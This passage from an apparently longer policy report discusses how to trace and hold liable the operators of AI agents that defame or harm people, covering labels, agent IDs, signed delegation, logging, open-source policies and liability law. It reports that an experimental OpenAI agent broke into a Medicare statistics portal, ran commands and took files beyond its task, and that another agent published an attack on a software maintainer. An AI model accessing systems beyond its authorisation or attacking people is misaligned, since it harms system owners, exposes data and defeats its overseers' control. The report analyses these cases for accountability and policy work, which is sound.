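The wording of the label may also matter, since "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated". The researchers collected their data in 2024, and people's trust in AI may have changed since. Hedrih adds that older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. So an AI label may slightly weaken an accusation, whether the accusation is true or false.

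Labels do even less about speech that harms without deceiving anybody. Viewers would have learned nothing new from a label on Trump's video of the Obamas, for example. A label saying that an intimate image is fake would also be little comfort to the woman in it. The EU has accepted this for such images. Since 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky explains, it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

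### Could a label become an excuse?

A label might even help an operator avoid blame. If a post labeled "generated by AI" turns out to be false, readers may already be inclined to blame the bot rather than the operator, because they knew a bot wrote it before anyone complained.

Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted labelled headlines because they assumed that AI had written them entirely without human supervision. That assumption would help an operator who wants to say that nobody at the campaign saw the post. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people who read that an AI had acted autonomously put much of the blame on it when the user had given only a vague goal.

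Other evidence suggests that labeling a bot could hurt its operator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought worse of a campaign that openly used a chatbot to contact them. A reader might likewise be angrier at a campaign that let a machine accuse someone of a crime than at one whose press officer made a mistake.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Gallegos and colleagues measured belief and sharing, not blame, and the studies of blame did not vary a label on a harmful post. A researcher could show people the same false accusation with different notices:

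| Notice on the post | What the reader learns |
| --- | --- |
| None | Neither that AI wrote it nor who is responsible |
| "AI-generated" | That AI wrote it |
| "Published by the Smith campaign" | Who is responsible |
| "AI-generated and published by the Smith campaign, which is responsible for it" | Both |

Participants would then learn that the accusation was false and rate how much they blamed the campaign. If blame were lowest with "AI-generated" alone, the label would be helping the campaign avoid blame. A notice that also names the campaign would probably remove most of that benefit, because readers would be less likely to infer that nobody was in charge. Legislators could reasonably require this notice without waiting for the experiment, since adding a name takes a campaign almost no effort or money.

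Labelling a bot's output offers little legal protection. The Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make an AI system's output lawful, so a correctly labelled accusation can still be defamatory.

### The case against compelled disclosure

Laws requiring bots to identify themselves let a bot say whatever it likes once it has disclosed what it is, but Lamo and Calo (2019) argue that the harm to free speech comes from enforcement. Their paper, *Regulating Bot Speech*, was the first legal analysis of how such laws might conflict with the First Amendment. They write that these laws fit poorly with their stated goals, risk unmasking anonymous speakers, and create "a scaffolding for censorship" by private companies and other governments.

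Rules requiring bots to identify themselves could unmask even people who have never used a bot. Suppose an anonymous account criticises a mayor, and the mayor's allies report it as an undisclosed bot. The most obvious way for the author to disprove this is to reveal who they are. Calo made the same point in Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, noting that American law generally protects a person's right to remain anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine against a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. A bot law that forced someone posting anonymously today to prove they were human could take away much of that protection.

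This explains some of the gaps in California's law. Platforms that had to find and label every bot would make mistakes, and they would have a reason to remove any account that looked suspicious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* warns that badly drafted labelling laws could silence less powerful communities, and suggests California's narrow statute as a possible template. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends expanding the commercial part of the law without appearing to target political content. That would make the law easier to defend in court, but could leave campaigns' bots uncovered. The law's narrowness protects anonymous critics, but it also makes the law useless to someone whom an agent has defamed.

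One reply is that the public doesn't need to know who runs an agent, because a platform or another trusted organisation could hold the operator's name privately and release it only through a legal process. American courts already have ways to handle such requests. Under the test from *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey case that courts in several other states have followed, someone who wants to unmask an anonymous critic must identify the exact statements at issue, produce evidence for each element of the claim, and try to notify the critic. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the critic's right to speak anonymously.

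With a process like this, nobody has to prove that an account is human. Shambaugh would ask the court to identify whoever was responsible for a false statement, and his claim would be the same whether that person had typed it or left an agent to write it. A mayor who merely disliked an anonymous account would have no false statement to show the judge. So the protection for anonymous human speakers could stay as strong as it is now, while people who run agents would have to leave a name a court could find.

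The objection still has some force, because hackers can steal stored names and a government can demand them without proper legal process. The Venezuelan reporters who spoke through AI presenters would have been in danger if their authorities could have looked them up. An organisation such as Connectas could avoid this by registering in their place.

A more ordinary problem is that a court order takes time and usually a lawyer, so many people an agent has insulted or frightened won't think it worth the trouble. The organisation that holds the operator's name could help them without revealing it. It could forward complaints to the operator and suspend the agent if nobody replied. Shambaugh could then at least have made sure that someone received his request to take the attack down.

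## How can an AI agent be tied to the person who runs it?

Traceability, the ability to find the person or organisation that runs a given AI agent, depends on someone recording who that is before anything goes wrong. Without a correct record, a platform cannot forward a complaint to the operator or give a court the operator's name.

A person defamed by an AI agent may need to prove who ran the agent, what they told it, which model wrote the post, and who could have stopped it. Without a name, she has nobody to sue. The instructions help show fault, and the model matters if she argues that its developer left out a safeguard.

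| What the target must show | Records that could show it | Who usually has them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the agent | Account registrations, payments for a model, a signed delegation | The platform, the model's provider, an identity service |
| What the operator told it | Messages, the system prompt, dated versions of the personality file | The operator, and perhaps the model's provider |
| Which model wrote the post | Logs of requests to the model, an identifier attached to the post | The operator and the model's provider |
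| Who could have stopped it | A list of who controlled the accounts, and the time each complaint arrived | The operator and the platform |

An AI agent's operator holds most of the evidence that links the two and has the most reason to get rid of it, so the main proposals try to place some of that evidence with other parties.

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and links to information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. The company that runs the AI for its users would issue the ID, and the agent would present it to each service it used.

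The ID would not normally show the user's name. The company could keep a private database connecting IDs to user accounts, and Chan and colleagues suggest that perhaps only government authorities should see who the user is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had similarly proposed identifiers that could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it.

Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different AI companies, and the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Investigators could trace a group of abusive social media accounts to one campaign in the same way. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might already be able to do this by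 tracing internet addresses, in which case IDs would only save time.

A service that receives an ID needs to check that nobody altered it in transit, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures largely handle the first two checks. The third is harder because an attacker could attach somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent. An innocent person might then be blamed for a smear, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

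Identifying only the model is much less useful. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents built from the same release of a model share a digital fingerprint. Scott Shambaugh might have learned from such a fingerprint which model wrote the attack on him, but thousands of other people could have been running that model.

### Signed delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a way for an agent to prove whom it acts for. It extends the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and works as follows:

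1. The person logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed digital record, or token, about them.
2. The person registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets a token of its own.
3. The person signs a third token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent shows its tokens to a website, which verifies them before letting it act.

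If a social network required these tokens, the hypothetical campaign consultant could not deny that he had authorised his agent to post on the campaign's account. But the tokens would provide little evidence of why the agent attacked the critic. Software can reliably enforce rules about which accounts or files an agent may use, but a rule such as "do not accuse anyone of a crime" has to be written in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too imprecise to rely on alone. They suggest firmly limiting the agent's access and also asking a person to approve risky actions, although people who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

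The industry has gone furthest with payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that records a customer's permission as a signed mandate, tied to the exact contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout. Merchants have a good reason to ask for proof because they lose money when an agent has no authority to buy, whereas a social network loses very little when an agent defames somebody.

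A similar mandate for speech would tie the operator's approval to the exact text of a post. It would settle whether the consultant had approved the bribery accusation, so a consultant who wanted to be able to deny approving it would sign a mandate only if the platform required one.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes credentials for agents that pass tasks to other agents. These credentials stop an agent from granting another agent more permissions than it has itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said a year earlier that it was too soon to tell whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. That still seems true for speech, since the protocols in use are mainly for shopping.

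### Keeping the instructions

The target needs logs to learn what the operator asked for. A useful log would record every instruction and when it was given, each version of the system prompt and personality file, the model used, the agent's searches and posts, and any human approval. It should also include complaints, because they show when the operator learned of the problem.

An operator who keeps his own log can edit it. He could make later changes detectable by regularly sending a digital fingerprint of the log to an outside service, which would not need to see the contents. The fingerprints would not reveal an instruction he never logged, such as one he gave through a different program.

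Courts can also punish people who destroy evidence. In American federal courts, if someone deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent in a lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that person. But the target can ask for this only after she has found the person to sue. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, was still anonymous when they arranged to delete the agent's virtual machine.

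The model's provider may have a copy of the records that the operator can't alter or delete, though often not for long. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete records of outside developers' requests after 30 days, and getting a court order to identify someone can easily take longer. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from certain high-risk systems for at least six months. Systems intended to influence how people vote can count as high-risk, so the rule might cover the consultant's agent, but not a hobbyist's bug-fixing agent.

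### A human who takes responsibility

Open-source projects have tried a simpler approach. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* makes contributors responsible for whatever their AI tools produce and asks them to disclose AI use with each proposed change. It forbids bots and agents from proposing changes or commenting directly. It does not ask for a legal name or contact details, so a contributor can accept responsibility under a pseudonym. JupyterHub's *Generative AI/LLM Contribution Policy* also asks a human to take responsibility for every contribution, including comments.

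The guide for mplhep, a plotting library for particle physicists, requires more precise records. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which identifies who submitted a change, because it is a legal statement about the right to submit the code. A separate "Assisted-by" line, which the Linux project standardised, names the AI software and model. Both lines are for code changes, so a blog post attacking a maintainer would not include them.

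Volunteers have to enforce these rules, relying mostly on contributors' honesty. In *AI/LLM discussion thread*, on a mailing list about open-source mapping software, erentar2002 (2026) praised matplotlib's approach but feared that outright bans would lead people to hide their use of AI. Matplotlib's rule also does more to keep agents out than to find the people behind them. A project or platform that admits agents could require each agent's profile to name a person who reads messages and can switch the agent off. This would take almost no effort and would have given Shambaugh someone to write to, provided the name was real.

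### How an operator can stay hidden

All four measures are easier to evade when the operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without going through the company that made it. False names and national borders cause further problems:

| Measure | Open-weight model on the operator's own computer | False identity | Operator in another country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent ID | No AI company is there to issue it | It leads to a false account | The company holding the name may ignore a foreign court |
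| Signed delegation | Works if the website demands it | It may prove only that someone controlled an email address | It proves who authorised the agent, but not that a court can reach them |
| Logs | The operator has the only copy | They may show the instruction but not who gave it | The target may need help from a foreign court |
| Named human | Works if the website demands it | The person does not exist | The target can write to them but may struggle to sue |

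Chan and colleagues leave agents that people run themselves to future work, but suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to anyone, like the one that gives websites their security certificates. An agent on a home computer still has to publish somewhere, so the website that carries its posts is the best place to check for an ID. For scam calls, Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID. A social network could let unidentified agents read posts but stop them from tagging strangers.

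Determined people will still buy or steal verified accounts. The checks would work better on hobbyists and campaign staff whose accounts are in their real names and who haven't planned to do anything wrong. MJ Rathbun's operator was in between. They had separated the agent from their own data but apparently didn't expect it to attack anybody.

Knowing the operator's name may not be enough if the operator lives abroad. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, US courts cannot enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as US law does, or the defendant would also have lost under US law. A German target could therefore win a defamation suit in Germany but be unable to collect damages from an operator in Texas.

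### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Even a well-known operator may be slow to say what its agent did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident involved hacking rather than harmful speech, but it tests what traceability can achieve, because OpenAI had developed and run the agent and kept records of its work.

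Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The company had asked an experimental internal model to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI said it had not authorised these actions, but acknowledged running the model without the full safeguards of its public products. It found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed.

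The dates below come mainly from government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach while reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
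| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal |
| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in New York |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologised |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. Albanese called this "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI said it had waited until it could describe the whole incident, but admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and on 6 October it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had botched its response (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry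 for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

The government also had delays. The email went unnoticed for about a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese also said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

OpenAI's reason for waiting is weak, because a two-line warning would have let the agency secure the portal while the investigation continued. The first report was also incomplete. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the 28 September statement listed credentials among the data the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this in between. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also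 found activity on three other agencies' websites and told the last of them only on 24 September.

The target of a public smear usually finds out about it without the operator's help. But if an agent privately emailed a false accusation to her employer, she might not know until the operator chose to tell her, as was the case with Services Australia.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another was to provide options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". A reporting duty would help the targets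 of harmful speech only if it covered such speech and required the operator to notify both the regulator and the person affected.

### Who pays when the operator is missing?

If the target can't find the operator, she may sue others who made the attack possible, such as the developer of the agent software, the model's provider or the website's host. To win a negligence claim, she must show that one of them owed her a duty and failed to take a reasonable precaution. Her best argument against a software developer might be that its agents, by default, publish posts about named people without approval. A model provider that had ignored earlier complaints about the same agent would also be vulnerable. In the United States, Section 230 will usually protect the host.

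Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing, would help her if the operator turned out to work for a campaign. It would not help her against the model's provider, because the provider does not employ its customers or direct their work.

Strict liability goes further by dropping the need to prove fault. English defamation law has long had a form of it. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had to pay damages to a barrister named Artemus Jones, although it said that the Artemus Jones in its humorous article was an invented character. Under a rule like this, an operator couldn't escape liability by saying that nobody meant the words. American courts can't adopt it for speech on matters of public concern, because *Gertz* requires some fault. Even where strict liability applies, the target still has to identify someone to hold liable.

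If the operator can't be identified, the plaintiff may also collect less from the other defendants. Suppose a jury sets damages at $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the unknown operator, 20% to the software developer and 10% to the model's provider. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either company. If each party owes only its own share, she gets $30,000 from the two companies, and both have a reason to blame the unknown operator. California's AB 316, which bans the autonomy defence, still allows them to do that.

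#### Duties on hosts

English law offers a better model for hosts. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence if it did not post the statement. It can lose the defence if the target can't identify the author and sends a proper complaint, and the website then fails to follow a set procedure. The website normally has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the author. If the author does not answer within about five days, the website has to take the statement down. An author who wants to keep it up must give the website a name and postal address, which the website may withhold from the target unless a court orders otherwise.

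This procedure would suit AI agents well. The host does not have to decide whether the accusation is true or whether a machine wrote it, and if the operator has stopped paying attention, the post comes down automatically. The main drawback is that a frightened human critic may let a true statement be removed rather than give anyone her address.

#### Insurance

Insurance can provide the money to pay a claim. Ordinary American business policies often cover defamation, but in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. A small firm that runs an agent should check whether its policy contains such an exclusion.

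Legislators could require insurance for agents, as they do for cars. European countries also have funds that compensate people injured by untraced drivers, and an equivalent fund could pay the targets of untraced agents. Such a fund would work poorly for most speech, though, because paying someone doesn't retract an accusation, and the amount of harm is much harder to verify than it is for a broken leg.

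### Product liability and legal personhood

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. But it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss.

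Shambaugh could not claim under the directive for harm to his reputation, nor could a company claim for contracts it lost over a false AI summary. Someone who developed diagnosed depression because an agent harassed her might have a claim against the software's manufacturer, but she would have to overcome the directive's statement that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the earlier directive, that a column's wrong advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper defective. She could reply that the agent was defective because it kept contacting her, whatever its messages contained.

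The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. That presumption could have helped the target of a smear, who can rarely prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented the smear. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Targets therefore still depend on national law, though the directive would not have identified an anonymous operator anyway.

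The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent a future operator from offering his agent as the defendant, but they change little at present, since courts do not treat AI systems as persons. They also don't determine which human is liable. Another Utah law from 2024 is more practical, because it bars a company accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

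### The costs of traceability

Systems that identify operators also create records of people who have done nothing wrong. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track a person's agents across websites. They suggest credentials that disclose only what a website needs, such as the fact that a verified person runs the agent. Complete logs are riskier than stored names, because an agent that reads someone's email may copy private messages into its logs.

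Small developers would face a heavier burden than large ones. A company such as OpenAI can issue IDs automatically, but people who run their own agents could be locked out of websites or forced to go through a large provider. Liability could also discourage volunteers from publishing free agent software. The revised Product Liability Directive avoids this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone injured by such software has no claim under the directive against the volunteers who wrote it.

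These burdens are easier to justify for some agents than others. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems handle money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. An agent that drafts code for its owner to check needs no public identity, but one that can publish claims about strangers overnight should have a reachable operator and a dated record of its instructions. Neither has to be expensive. MJ Rathbun's operator could have kept every version of the personality file with Git, free software that programmers use to track changes to code. An operator who doesn't want to keep such a record can instead read the agent's posts before they go out.
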